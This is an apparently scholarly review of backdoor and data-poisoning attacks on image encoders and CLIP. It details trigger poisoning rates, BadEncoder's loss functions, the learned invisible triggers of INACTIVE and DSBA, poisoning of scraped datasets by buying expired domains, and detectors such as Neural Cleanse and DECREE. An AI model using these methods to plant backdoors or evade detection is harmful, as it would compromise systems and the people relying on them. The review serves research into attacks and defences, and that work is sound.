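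The image-text version of Noisy Alignment drops the composite images. Chen and colleagues put the trigger on ordinary pictures and pair them with sentences naming the target class, which is essentially Carlini and Terzis's method. With 250 poisoned pairs in a set of 50,000, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 87.1% when the trigger was on pictures of the target class. Chen and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 0.05%, but 250 in 50,000 is 0.5%. The attack also succeeded at least 99% of the time when they fine-tuned released CLIP and SigLIP models on poisoned data.

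Poisoned pictures from the image-only attacks also worked when added to CLIP's training data. Noisy Alignment's composites reached 91.3%, and the simple patch attack reached 99.9%. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, the composites had reached 84.8% and the patch attack only 50.9%. Careful layout therefore seems to matter much less when the training data includes captions.

In 2024, Liang and colleagues introduced BadCLIP, an attack designed to make the backdoor survive later training. It optimises the trigger so that triggered pictures lie close to both the text and the pictures of the target class. In *Neural Antidote* (2025), BadCLIP's success rate fell only from 98.8% to 94.4% after the defence CleanCLIP, which trains the encoder further on clean pairs. The same defence cut an ordinary patch attack's success rate from 96.5% to 19.4%. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based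 Matching and Alignment* (2025) classes BadCLIP with attacks that also change the training process, so these figures may overstate what poisoned data alone can do. A successor, *BadCLIP++* (2026), reports near-perfect success at a poisoning rate of 0.3% in tests that included nineteen defences.

### Poisoning rates and numbers of images

Carlini and Terzis describe image-text training as needing orders of magnitude less poison than earlier attacks. That is true of the rates, but much less so of the number of images:

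| Trigger attack | Training set | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, images only | about 130,000 | 650 | 0.5% | 9.3% |
| CorruptEncoder, images only | about 130,000 | 650 | 0.5% | 96.2% |
| Noisy Alignment, image-text | 50,000 | 250 | 0.5% | 100% |
| CorruptEncoder, image-text | 500,000 | 500 | 0.1% | 57–98% |
| Huang and colleagues, image-text, ResNet-50 | 2.3 million | about 230 | 0.01% | 100% |
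| Carlini and Terzis, image-text | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |

All six attacks used between about 230 and 650 poisoned images. Their poisoning rates differ by a factor of 50, mostly because the training sets differ in size. Captions probably make poisoning more efficient. When Saha and colleagues patched about 1,300 of the 1.28 million images in the full ImageNet, without captions, the success rate was only 2%. But no experiment has compared the best image-only and image-text attacks on training sets of the same size.

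Carlini and Terzis tested whether a few hundred poisoned images would still be enough in a much larger dataset by fixing the number of poisoned pairs and varying the size of the training set. With 300 poisoned pairs, the effect was about the same at 50,000 training pairs as at three million. With 75, it persisted up to one million and weakened at two and three million. They conclude that the dataset can grow without weakening the attack as long as the number of poisoned pairs is above some threshold.

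This experiment measured how similar the embeddings of different triggered pictures were to one another, rather than the attack success rate, which would have required training many more models. In a poisoned encoder their average cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pictures. A classifier will probably give pictures with such similar embeddings the same class, but not necessarily the target class. Dai and colleagues found embeddings grouped this tightly even where attacks mostly failed. The experiment therefore shows that 300 poisoned pairs in a larger dataset were enough for the encoder to recognise the trigger, but not whether they were enough to get triggered pictures classified as the target class.

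The attacks on single pictures suggest that dataset size does matter. Success fell from 40% on Conceptual Captions to 20% on YFCC, even though the number of poisoned pairs rose in proportion to the size of the dataset. But YFCC is also noisier. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons the captions instead of the pictures, also needed more poisoned pairs on YFCC and attributes this to the noise.

For language models, there is stronger evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that nearly the same number of poisoned documents worked on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. These models learn to predict text, so the result may not carry over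 to image encoders.

### Getting poisoned images into a scraped dataset

Many large image-text datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some of the domains in these lists have expired. Anyone who buys such a domain can replace its images for everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

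The researchers estimated that controlling roughly 40,000 pictures, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public list of about 408 million pairs, would cost at most $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.08% of Conceptual Captions, or about 2,600 pictures, nearly nine times as many as Carlini and Terzis needed for their trigger attack. The researchers also bought several domains from each of ten datasets and logged requests without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

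An attacker who buys a domain cannot change the captions, but can choose image addresses whose captions already contain a word such as "apple" and put unrelated pictures there. The dataset's creators have already done their filtering by then, but a user who checks again whether each picture matches its caption could still catch many of the replacements.

Carlini and colleagues tested this by training one CLIP model on LAION-400M after replacing some of the pictures in their local copy. They chose a false class for each of ten pictures and paired each picture with 1,000 captions naming its false class. Zero-shot classification assigned six of the ten to the false class. Each attack used 0.00025% of the data (the paper's appendix misprints this as 0.000025%). In another ten attacks, also with 1,000 copies each, they tried to make a safety filter flag harmless pictures as unsafe, and nine succeeded.

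These attacks show that an attacker without control of the captions can change how a model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs treats particular pictures. None of them used a trigger, so they do not show how many poisoned pairs a backdoor would need at that scale. If it needed 0.01%, the attacker would have to find about 40,000 pictures with suitable captions, and the cheapest domains may not supply that many for one class.

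The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. They searched Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M for domains where both the owner and the images had changed, and the only match belonged to a domain trader serving advertisements.

Dataset maintainers can block the swap by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The maintainers of six datasets in the study adopted this after the researchers contacted them. Checking hashes also rejects many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Hashes also don't protect against pictures that were poisoned before the dataset's creators collected them.

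Repeated pictures can enter a dataset without any attacker. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures in Conceptual Captions with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. They then searched for patterns that would make CLIP models connect any picture with that caption. The patterns they found worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test pictures with their own model and 98.9% with a released OpenCLIP model. They call this an unintentional backdoor. But such a search can also find patterns that fool a clean model, so the success rates alone do not prove that the cake pictures were the cause. Even so, hundreds of near-copies with one caption can get through a dataset's cleaning, as these pictures did.

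### From 100 classes to billions of images

Buying domains would not work against an encoder like DINOv3, whose training images came mainly from Instagram. If the number of poisoned images matters, 650 might be enough to plant a backdoor in such an encoder, but if their share of the training set matters, the attacker would need millions. Experiments on 100-class subsets cannot show which is closer to the truth.

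Those experiments also differ from web-scale training in ways that favour the attacker. In ImageNet-100, 650 pictures equal half the target class, while a web collection may contain hundreds of thousands of clean pictures of the same thing. The small encoders trained on each poisoned picture 200 or 300 times, whereas training on billions of images usually repeats each one far fewer times.

Larger encoders may be easier to backdoor. In Carlini and Terzis's tests, images with the trigger never clustered together in a model with one million parameters, sometimes did with five million, and always did with 30 million. All of these models are far smaller than DINOv3, which has about seven billion parameters.

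## Editing a released encoder so that triggered images match a reference image

In BadEncoder, Jia and colleagues directly train a finished encoder to give triggered images the same embedding as an image of the target class. The attacker doesn't need to add images to the encoder's original training set, however large it is, or rely on random crops or captions to link the trigger to the target class.

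### Three losses

The attacker starts with a clean encoder f and makes a copy f′ to edit. They also need a shadow dataset D of unlabelled pictures and a set R of reference images, which in most of the experiments was a single photograph from the internet. Let x ⊕ e be the picture x with the trigger e added, and let s be cosine similarity. The three losses are

$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|\,|R|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{r \in R} s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

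$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big), \qquad L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

and the attacker trains f′ to minimise L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, with both weights set to 1 by default.

- L₀ creates the backdoor. It is lowest when every triggered shadow image has the same embedding as the reference image.
- L₁ keeps the reference image where the clean encoder put it, so that a user's classifier still puts it in the target class.
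- L₂ keeps clean shadow images where the clean encoder put them, so that the user's classifier stays accurate.

The attacker's target is the reference image's embedding, which is as definite as a label would be. None of the losses uses labels or the positive and negative pairs of contrastive training.

In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 or STL10 with SimCLR, then edited them for 200 passes over 50,000 shadow images. The trigger was a 10×10 white square in the lower right corner of a 32×32 image.

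### What happens when the attacker leaves out one loss

Jia and colleagues removed each loss in turn from an attack on a CIFAR-10 encoder, with STL10 as the user's task and "truck" as the target class. A classifier built on the clean encoder was 76.14% accurate and put 10.38% of triggered images in the truck class.

| Loss removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
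| L₀ (triggered images match the reference) | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| L₁ (the reference stays in place) | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| L₂ (clean images stay in place) | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Without L₀, nothing links the trigger to the reference image, and the success rate is about the same as with a clean encoder. Without L₁, training can also lower L₀ by moving the reference image's embedding towards those of the triggered images. The classifier may then no longer label the reference image as a truck, which would explain why the attack only partly works.

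The last row is more surprising, because L₂ is there to preserve accuracy. But the attack works only if the classifier still recognises the reference image. Jia and colleagues found that without L₂, the classifier became less accurate and misclassified the reference image, so triggered images that matched it were no longer classified as trucks.

A small calculation shows how L₂ prevents this. Suppose the reference image has an average similarity of 0.2 in the clean encoder to other pictures, whether or not they contain the trigger. Before editing, L₀ is −0.2 and the other two losses are −1, for a total of −2.2. A perfect backdoor would bring the total to −3.

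An encoder that gave every picture the reference image's embedding would be useless, yet its L₀ and L₁ would both be −1, the lowest possible values. Without L₂, it would therefore minimize the loss. Its L₂ would be −0.2, making the total −2.2, no better than before the editing. The real encoder kept an accuracy of 50%, so it collapsed only partially.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ need little tuning. The attack worked once both were above a threshold. Its success began to fall when λ₂ rose above about 1 but stayed stable with λ₁ as high as 10.

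### Results on small encoders, Google's encoder and CLIP

Jia and colleagues also attacked two released encoders, OpenAI's CLIP and one that Google trained on ImageNet. Each pair of figures in the table compares the clean encoder with the edited one.

| Encoder | User's task | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL10 | 76.1% → 76.2% | 10.4% → 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 81.8% → 82.3% | 2.8% → 98.6% |
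| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 58.5% → 69.3% | 37.5% → 99.1% |
| STL10 | CIFAR-10 | 86.8% → 86.6% | 12.3% → 98.5% |
| STL10 | GTSRB | 76.1% → 76.6% | 1.7% → 95.0% |
| STL10 | SVHN | 55.4% → 65.6% | 46.1% → 97.6% |
| Google, ImageNet | STL10 | 95.7% → 95.7% | 10.2% → 100.0% |
| Google, ImageNet | GTSRB | 76.5% → 78.4% | 5.5% → 98.9% |
| Google, ImageNet | SVHN | 72.6% → 73.8% | 32.3% → 99.9% |
| CLIP | STL10 | 97.1% → 96.7% | 10.0% → 99.8% |
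| CLIP | GTSRB | 82.4% → 82.1% | 5.4% → 99.3% |
| CLIP | SVHN | 70.6% → 70.3% | 20.8% → 100.0% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | STL10 | 94.6% → 92.8% | 10.1% → 100.0% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | GTSRB | 29.8% → 29.8% | 2.0% → 99.8% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | SVHN | 11.7% → 11.2% | 53.6% → 100.0% |

The success rate was at least 95% in every case, far higher and steadier than in most data-poisoning attacks. The largest loss of accuracy was 1.8 percentage points, for zero-shot CLIP on STL10. On SVHN, editing the two small encoders raised accuracy by more than ten points. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training gave the encoders better features for this noisy dataset, where many pictures contain distracting digits.

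Zero-shot classification is a stricter test of L₂ than the other evaluations. A classifier trained on the edited encoder can partly compensate for shifts in the clean embeddings because it learns from the shifted ones. A zero-shot classifier compares image embeddings with text embeddings from CLIP's unmodified text encoder, so the clean image embeddings have to stay where they were.

Except in the zero-shot tests, the user's classifier was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons. Shrinking the layers to 128 and 64 neurons made no difference (99.90% success), but the experiments did not include a linear probe, which has no hidden layers. The zero-shot results suggest that hidden layers aren't essential to the attack, because choosing the sentence vector with the highest cosine similarity is a linear rule, although the user doesn't learn its weights from pictures.

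The results were also stable when other settings changed. A patch of random colours worked as well as a white one. The lowest figure in a series of such tests was 93.96%, when the user trained the classifier with a higher learning rate. The patch did have to reach a minimum size, which with the CIFAR-10 encoder was about 3×3 pixels for SVHN, 5×5 for STL10 and 10×10 for GTSRB. One edited encoder can also carry backdoors for several tasks at once.

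An older method, the Latent Backdoor Attack, plants a backdoor in a classifier trained on labelled data, which users adapt to build their own classifiers. When Jia and colleagues adapted the attack to encoders, its success rate was between 0.2% and 24%. The method needs many labelled images of the target class, but they gave it the same single reference image as BadEncoder, so the comparison probably understates how well it works.

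### How many shadow images the attacker needs

On the CIFAR-10 encoder, BadEncoder worked well once the shadow dataset was larger than about 20% of the original training set, or 10,000 images. It also worked on two encoders trained on far more data, using shadow datasets that were much smaller relative to their training sets. For Google's encoder, Jia and colleagues used 1% of ImageNet's training images, about 12,800 pictures. For CLIP, which had learned from 400 million image-text pairs, they used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

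The shadow images also don't have to resemble the original training data. Jia and colleagues edited the CIFAR-10 encoder with three shadow datasets of 10,000 images each: part of its own training set, CIFAR-10 test images that it had never seen, and photographs of food from the Food101 dataset. These are the attack success rates:

| User's task | Training images | Test images | Food photographs |
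|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GTSRB | 98.2% | 97.5% | 93.3% |
| SVHN | 98.3% | 98.1% | 84.8% |

Clean accuracy with food photographs was at most 0.2 percentage points below that of the clean encoder. A third party without the original data can therefore carry out the attack, though with a somewhat lower success rate on some tasks. The CLIP experiment also supports this, since OpenAI had not released CLIP's training data.

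### Why one photograph of a truck works and another fails

The attack places triggered images next to the reference image, so its success depends on which class the user's classifier gives that image. Jia and colleagues tested this with three photographs of trucks from the internet:

| Reference image | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Truck 0 | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Truck 1 | 76.10% | 11.64% |
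| Truck 2 | 75.63% | 0.23% |
| All three | 75.33% | 99.24% |

The classifier recognised the first photograph as a truck and misclassified the other two. The 0.23% rate for Truck 2 is far below the 10.38% measured with a clean encoder. STL10 has 8,000 test images, of which 800 show trucks, and the classifier labelled only about 18 of the triggered images as trucks. The trigger must therefore have moved even real trucks out of their class. The backdoor still controlled the classifier's output, but it sent images to a class that the attacker had not chosen.

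Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack works as long as the classifier recognises at least one of the reference images, but they base this on one set of three photographs and one task. They don't explain why one recognised photograph is enough when the other two are misclassified. A possible reason is that, with several reference images, L₀ is lowest when the feature vectors of triggered images point in the average direction of the references' feature vectors, and the features shared by three photographs of trucks are probably those that identify them as trucks.

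The main results assume that the classifier recognises the reference image. The attacker can't be sure of this in advance because they can't see the user's labelled data. They could use several reference images, or train their own classifier on similar public data and check how it labels each candidate. The check is easy for zero-shot CLIP because the attacker can run the same text encoder as the user.

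### Why invisible triggers from supervised attacks fail

Backdoor attacks on supervised classifiers can use triggers that are less visible than a patch. WaNet warps the whole image very slightly, and other attacks apply a photo filter or add a faint pattern that differs for each image. The obvious next step is to replace BadEncoder's white square with one of these triggers.

In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, which introduced the detector DECREE, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested this attack with different triggers on a CIFAR-10 encoder, with STL10 as the user's task. The success rate was 99.73% with a patch, but only 10.23% with WaNet and 10.02% with a hidden pattern that varied between pictures. They concluded that existing attacks on self-supervised encoders work well only with a patch that is the same on every picture.

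This was too broad as a general claim, since CTRL's faint waves had already worked in data-poisoning attacks. Feng and colleagues' explanation is also doubtful. They argue that a supervised attack has a concrete target label, while self-supervised learning uses only matching and non-matching pairs. But they tested with BadEncoder's losses, which contain no such pairs and do have a concrete target.

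Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023) soon provided a counterexample among edited encoders as well. In *GhostEncoder*, they used a neural network to hide a short text in each picture, which leaves faint noise that differs from picture to picture. They trained a clean encoder to move such pictures towards a reference image, and reported 96.57% success for a CIFAR-10 encoder with STL10 as the user's task. Feng and colleagues' hidden pattern, a trigger of the same general kind, had failed on the same pair of datasets, and the results don't show why this one worked.

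*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the failures. An encoder trained contrastively to ignore cropping and recolouring may also ignore a trigger that resembles such changes.

If the encoder gives a picture the same embedding with and without the trigger, two of BadEncoder's losses conflict, because L₀ pulls that embedding towards the reference image's embedding while L₂ holds it in place. Training can lower both losses only if the encoder first learns to distinguish the two versions. This is easy when the trigger is a white square but hard when it is a change that the encoder has learned to ignore.

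Zhang, Wang and colleagues support their account with a theorem about a perfectly trained encoder, meaning one that gives all altered versions of a picture the same embedding. If the trigger is one of those alterations, a triggered picture has the same embedding as any other altered version, so the trigger cannot act as a backdoor. The theorem applies only if the encoder stays perfectly trained. The attacker is changing the weights, and BadEncoder's losses do not require the edited encoder to keep giving all altered versions the same embedding. The theorem therefore makes the difficulty plausible but does not prove that editing must fail.

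They also tested whether a SimCLR encoder could distinguish WaNet images from ordinary augmented views. The encoder distinguished them poorly, and the two groups largely overlapped in a plot of the embeddings.

### How INACTIVE learns a trigger that the encoder can see

INACTIVE, the attack that Zhang, Wang and colleagues built on this idea, trains the trigger together with the encoder. A small network called the injector takes a picture x and returns a slightly changed picture x′. Three losses guide the injector:

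- The disentangling loss moves triggered pictures away from ordinary altered views.
- The alignment loss is BadEncoder's L₀, which brings the embeddings of triggered pictures close to the reference image.
- The stealth loss keeps the triggered picture similar to the original, using several standard measures of image similarity.

The disentangling loss compares colours. If x̃ is a view of x made with the alterations from the encoder's original training, then

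$$L_{\text{disentangle}} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{c \in \{H,S,V,L\}} \lVert c(x') - c(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2$$

where H, S, V and L are the hue, saturation, brightness value and lightness of every pixel. The minus sign means that training increases the distance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose colour because most contrastive methods recolour their training views.

The attacker first trains the injector alone with the disentangling and stealth losses, then updates the injector and the encoder in turn. The encoder's loss is BadEncoder's L₀ + L₁ + L₂, so the new part of the attack is the trigger.

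The table compares INACTIVE's success rate with those of three ready-made triggers implanted through BadEncoder's procedure. Kelvin is an Instagram-style photo filter.

| Encoder | User's task | WaNet | CTRL waves | Kelvin filter | INACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 8.7% | 18.6% | 99.6% |
| STL10 | GTSRB | 5.2% | 8.2% | 73.0% | 98.0% |
| STL10 | SVHN | 16.8% | 3.3% | 38.0% | 99.8% |
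| CIFAR-10 | STL10 | 9.8% | 16.9% | 1.2% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 5.5% | 98.0% | 2.5% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 18.0% | 40.9% | 22.1% | 98.8% |
| Average | | 10.9% | 29.3% | 25.9% | 99.1% |

INACTIVE shows that triggers other than patches can work well on edited encoders. CTRL's waves, one of the ready-made triggers, had a 98.0% success rate on GTSRB but only 16.9% on STL10, although both attacks started from a CIFAR-10 encoder. The trigger's resemblance to the alterations used in training can't explain this difference, because it would be the same in both cases.

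Some of the failures may instead come from the reference image. With the Kelvin filter on STL10, only 1.2% of triggered pictures were classified as trucks, even though 10% showed trucks. That looks more like the result for Truck 2, where the backdoor led to the wrong class, than like a trigger with no effect.

INACTIVE also worked on encoders trained with MoCo, SimSiam, BYOL and SwAV, with attack success rates from 96.9% to 100%. On Google's ImageNet encoder, the success rate averaged 98.7% over three tasks. On CLIP with SVHN, it was 99.95%, while accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.0%. Average accuracy in the main comparison barely changed, from 73.0% to 73.1%, but gains on SVHN offset losses of 2.1 points on STL10 and 2.7 on GTSRB with the CIFAR-10 encoder.

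### Which part of INACTIVE matters most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the attack on the STL10 encoder and measured the success rate again:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 99.6% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| No alignment loss for the injector | 10.2% | 7.5% | 23.4% |
| Injector not trained in advance | 75.3% | 73.3% | 13.9% |
| No disentangling loss | 67.8% | 52.3% | 62.6% |

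The alignment loss has by far the largest effect. Without it, the encoder is still trained to match triggered images to the reference image, but the trigger is no longer adjusted to make this easier, and the attack fails much as it does with a ready-made trigger.

The evidence for the disentangling loss is mixed. In the original table, the last version lacks both this loss and the injector's pre-training, so the fair comparison is with the row above it. In that comparison, removing the loss lowers the score by about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on GTSRB, but raises it substantially on SVHN. These results support training the trigger and the encoder together more strongly than they support the theory about training alterations.

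INACTIVE's triggers are hard to see. Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed five trained participants 100 ImageNet pictures per attack, half of them triggered. The participants misjudged 49.5% of INACTIVE's pictures, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 29.2% for CTRL and 6.4% for BadEncoder's patch. They note that slight colour changes can still reveal that a picture is triggered.

The trigger is also fainter in some tasks than in others. For the STL10 encoder and CIFAR-10 pictures, the reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 1 on the 0-to-255 colour scale. For the CIFAR-10 encoder and STL10 pictures, it corresponds to about 16, twice the maximum change that BLTO allows to any colour value.

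As with CTRL's waves, the attacker also has to alter the image file, because each test picture must pass through the injector.

### What DSBA adds

*DSBA* (Dynamic Stealthy Backdoor Attack; Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) also trains a trigger network and an encoder together. It updates only the trigger network for the first half of training, then alternates between the two.

DSBA differs from INACTIVE in two main ways. First, the attacker sets the target by averaging the embeddings of three to five reference images, using more when the images differ more from one another. This should make the attack less dependent on a single photograph, although the paper does not repeat the test with good and bad reference images.

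The second is an extra loss that makes the embeddings of triggered pictures resemble those of clean pictures in average, spread and overall distribution. It is meant to keep the triggered pictures from forming the tight, separate cluster that detectors look for. Removing this loss lowered the success rate only slightly, from 99.67% to 99.51%.

The three attacks assume different kinds of access:

| | BadEncoder | INACTIVE | DSBA |
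|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | provider or third party | provider or third party | provider |
| Knowledge of the encoder's training | none beyond the clean encoder | training method and image alterations | full control of training |
| Reference images | one by default | one by default | three to five |
| Trigger | fixed patch | changes with each picture | changes with each picture |

INACTIVE's extra requirement is easy to meet when an encoder's developers publish their training recipe. DSBA's stated requirement may be stricter than necessary, because its algorithm starts from a finished clean encoder, as BadEncoder's does. Wang, Hasan and colleagues also write that the attacker doesn't know the user's task, but the attacker collects reference images for a particular task and class. Training took about ten hours on one A100 graphics card, twice as long as for BadEncoder.

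DSBA's success rate was between 93.1% and 99.7% on nine combinations of encoder and task, with an average of 96.0%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. For comparison, Wang, Hasan and colleagues re-ran INACTIVE in the version from its 2024 preprint, under the name IMPERATIVE. The table sets their results beside those that INACTIVE's designers published:

| Encoder | User's task | INACTIVE, as published | INACTIVE, re-run | DSBA |
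|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL10 | 99.7% | 87.2% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 98.7% | 82.5% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.8% | 75.1% | 94.9% |
| STL10 | CIFAR-10 | 99.6% | 76.7% | 99.7% |
| STL10 | GTSRB | 98.0% | 79.5% | 96.4% |
| STL10 | SVHN | 99.8% | 80.1% | 95.7% |

DSBA beats the re-run version of INACTIVE in every case, but INACTIVE's published results are higher than DSBA's in five of the six. GhostEncoder also did worse in the re-run, scoring 80.2% on the pair of datasets where its original paper reported 96.6%. The claim that DSBA is more effective than earlier attacks therefore depends on whether these re-runs were faithful. DSBA may also be hard to reproduce, because the paper's text and pseudocode give different schedules for the second half of training.

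DSBA's triggers are sometimes more visible than its design suggests. A penalty discourages the trigger network from changing a colour value by more than a set limit, typically 8 out of 255. But the image quality reported for the CIFAR-10 encoder and STL10 pictures corresponds to a typical change of about 18, so the penalty did not enforce the limit in that case.

The main comparisons in the INACTIVE and DSBA papers don't show how often their learned triggers would work on a clean encoder. Both trigger networks learn to move images towards the reference image, and a network trained this way can find changes that fool an unedited encoder. Chen and colleagues found that BLTO's learned trigger did this on CIFAR-10. For BadEncoder's white square, the baseline above shows that the edited weights cause most of the effect. Running the finished INACTIVE and DSBA trigger networks on the original encoder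 would show how much of their success comes from the backdoor.

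## Detecting triggered images by their clustering, and attacks that avoid it

BadEncoder gives nearly every triggered image the same embedding as a reference image. This makes the attack reliable, but it also makes the triggered images cluster together. Researchers have built detectors that look for this clustering, and attackers have since trained encoders to hide it. The first defences researchers tried against BadEncoder, however, examined the user's classifier instead of the encoder.

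### Scanning the user's classifier

Neural Cleanse checks whether a trained classifier contains a backdoor. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign images of other classes to that class. A backdoored class usually needs a much smaller pattern than the others, because the classifier has already learned to assign images with the trigger to it. The method then computes an anomaly index, which is the distance between a class's pattern size and the median, relative to the typical variation. It flags a class as backdoored if the index is above 2.

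Jia and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, which flags a classifier when its anomaly index exceeds 2, on three classifiers built on backdoored CIFAR-10 encoders. The index was 1.94 for GTSRB, 1.34 for SVHN and 1.25 for STL10, so the method missed all three, though it came close on GTSRB.

Feng and colleagues had more success with SVHN, where their index for a similar backdoored classifier was 2.18. In a separate speed test on SVHN, Neural Cleanse missed only one backdoored encoder, and ABS, another classifier scanner, missed none. Neural Cleanse can therefore detect BadEncoder in some cases. Neither group reported the index for matching clean classifiers, so these tests don't show how often Neural Cleanse would raise false alarms.

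A more basic problem is that the defender has to scan the right classifier. Feng and colleagues used the same encoder, whose target class was the digit "one", to build classifiers for STL10 and GTSRB, which have no digit classes. The index fell to 1.23 for STL10 and 1.49 for GTSRB. This is somewhat surprising, because triggered images with nearly identical embeddings should still all be assigned to one class, even if it isn't the attacker's. A user who scans one classifier and finds nothing therefore cannot assume that the encoder is safe for other tasks. In zero-shot classification, there is no trained classifier to scan.

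To detect backdoors with MNTD, the defender builds many clean and backdoored "shadow" models, records their outputs on a set of inputs, and trains a meta-classifier to tell the two groups apart. Jia and colleagues used 200 shadow classifiers of each kind and tested 50 meta-classifiers on ten clean and ten backdoored downstream classifiers. Every meta-classifier was 50% accurate, the same as guessing, probably because each one put all 20 classifiers in the same class.

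Jia and colleagues suspect that MNTD fails because BadEncoder does not tamper with the training of the downstream classifier. MNTD's backdoored shadow classifiers learned their triggers during their own training, so they were poor examples of what the meta-classifier had to detect.

Jia and colleagues applied MNTD directly to encoders, using shadow encoders they had backdoored with BadEncoder, and its accuracy was 52%. The test covered only three clean and three backdoored encoders, so the figure is imprecise. They acknowledge that more shadow models might help, and MNTD's designers had tried up to 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored ones. Feng and colleagues consider that number impractical for encoders, since creating one backdoored encoder through contrastive training can take 48 hours.

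### Far from clean images and close to each other

A detector that works on the encoder can check whether triggered images lie far from clean images in embedding space, or whether they lie unusually close to one another, which is called concentration. Tao, Wang and colleagues measured both in encoders backdoored with BadEncoder, in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*. Across nine combinations of encoder and task, the average cosine similarity was 0.96 between triggered images and 0.33 between clean images.

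To measure how far the triggered images lie from the clean ones, they used the sliced Wasserstein distance. It projects both sets of embeddings onto a random line, compares the two sets of values, and repeats this for many lines:

$$d = \left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\int_0^1 \left|F_c^s(z) - F_b^s(z)\right|^2 dz\right)^{1/2}$$

S is the number of lines. On line s, a share z of the clean embeddings lies below F_c^s(z), and the same share of the triggered embeddings lies below F_b^s(z). Tao and colleagues then divide d by σ, the standard deviation of the clean embeddings. For BadEncoder, this relative distance averaged 12.27.

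A one-dimensional example shows why the two signs are separate. Suppose three clean images have the values −1, 0 and 1, so σ is 0.82. If three triggered images have the values 4, 5 and 6, each lies 5 away from its clean counterpart, and the relative distance is 5/0.82, or about 6.1. These images are far from the clean ones but just as spread out. If all three triggered images have the value 0, the relative distance is only 1, although the images are identical.

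BadEncoder's losses explain both signs. They pull every triggered image towards the same reference, which creates the concentration. They also use cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, so triggered embeddings can become unusually long. Tao and colleagues found that triggered embeddings contained a few values above 1, while nearly all the values in clean embeddings were below 1. When they added a constraint to keep the lengths similar, the relative distance for GTSRB fell from 12.95 to 5.43, so length accounted for more than half of the distance in that case.

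### DECREE: searching for a small pattern that makes embeddings alike

Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that sends images to a given class. DECREE, Feng and colleagues' detector, adapts this search to work without classes by looking for a small pattern that gives different images the same embedding.

The defender starts with a set of clean images and two adjustable quantities: a pattern t and a mask m that says how much of each original pixel to keep. A stamped image is

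$$x' = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot t$$

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where m is 1 the original pixel stays, and where m is 0 the pattern replaces it. The defender then solves

$$\min_{m,t}\; \lVert 1-m\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \cos\big(f(x'_p),\, f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

for a batch of N images. The first expression adds up how much of the image the pattern replaces. The condition requires the stamped images to have almost identical embeddings.

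Any encoder will meet the condition if the pattern covers the whole picture, since all the stamped images are then the same. A backdoored encoder should meet it with a much smaller pattern. DECREE flags an encoder if the pattern covers less than 10% of the image, or about 102 pixels of a 32×32 picture. (The formula that Feng and colleagues printed minimises m itself, which would favour the largest pattern. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which reproduces DECREE for its own tests, measures the replaced area as above and uses the same threshold.)

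Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean encoders and 333 that had been backdoored with either BadEncoder or Carlini and Terzis's caption attack. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. The three it missed all came from the caption attack with "one" as the target word. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds, while training a downstream classifier for Neural Cleanse took about an hour.

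DECREE's search often recovers only part of the trigger. BadEncoder's 10×10 square covers 9.8% of a small image, but the pattern DECREE found covered only 3.7% on average. When the square was enlarged to 14×14, which covers 19% of the image, the pattern it found covered 4.9%. The threshold can therefore catch triggers that cover more than 10% of the image.

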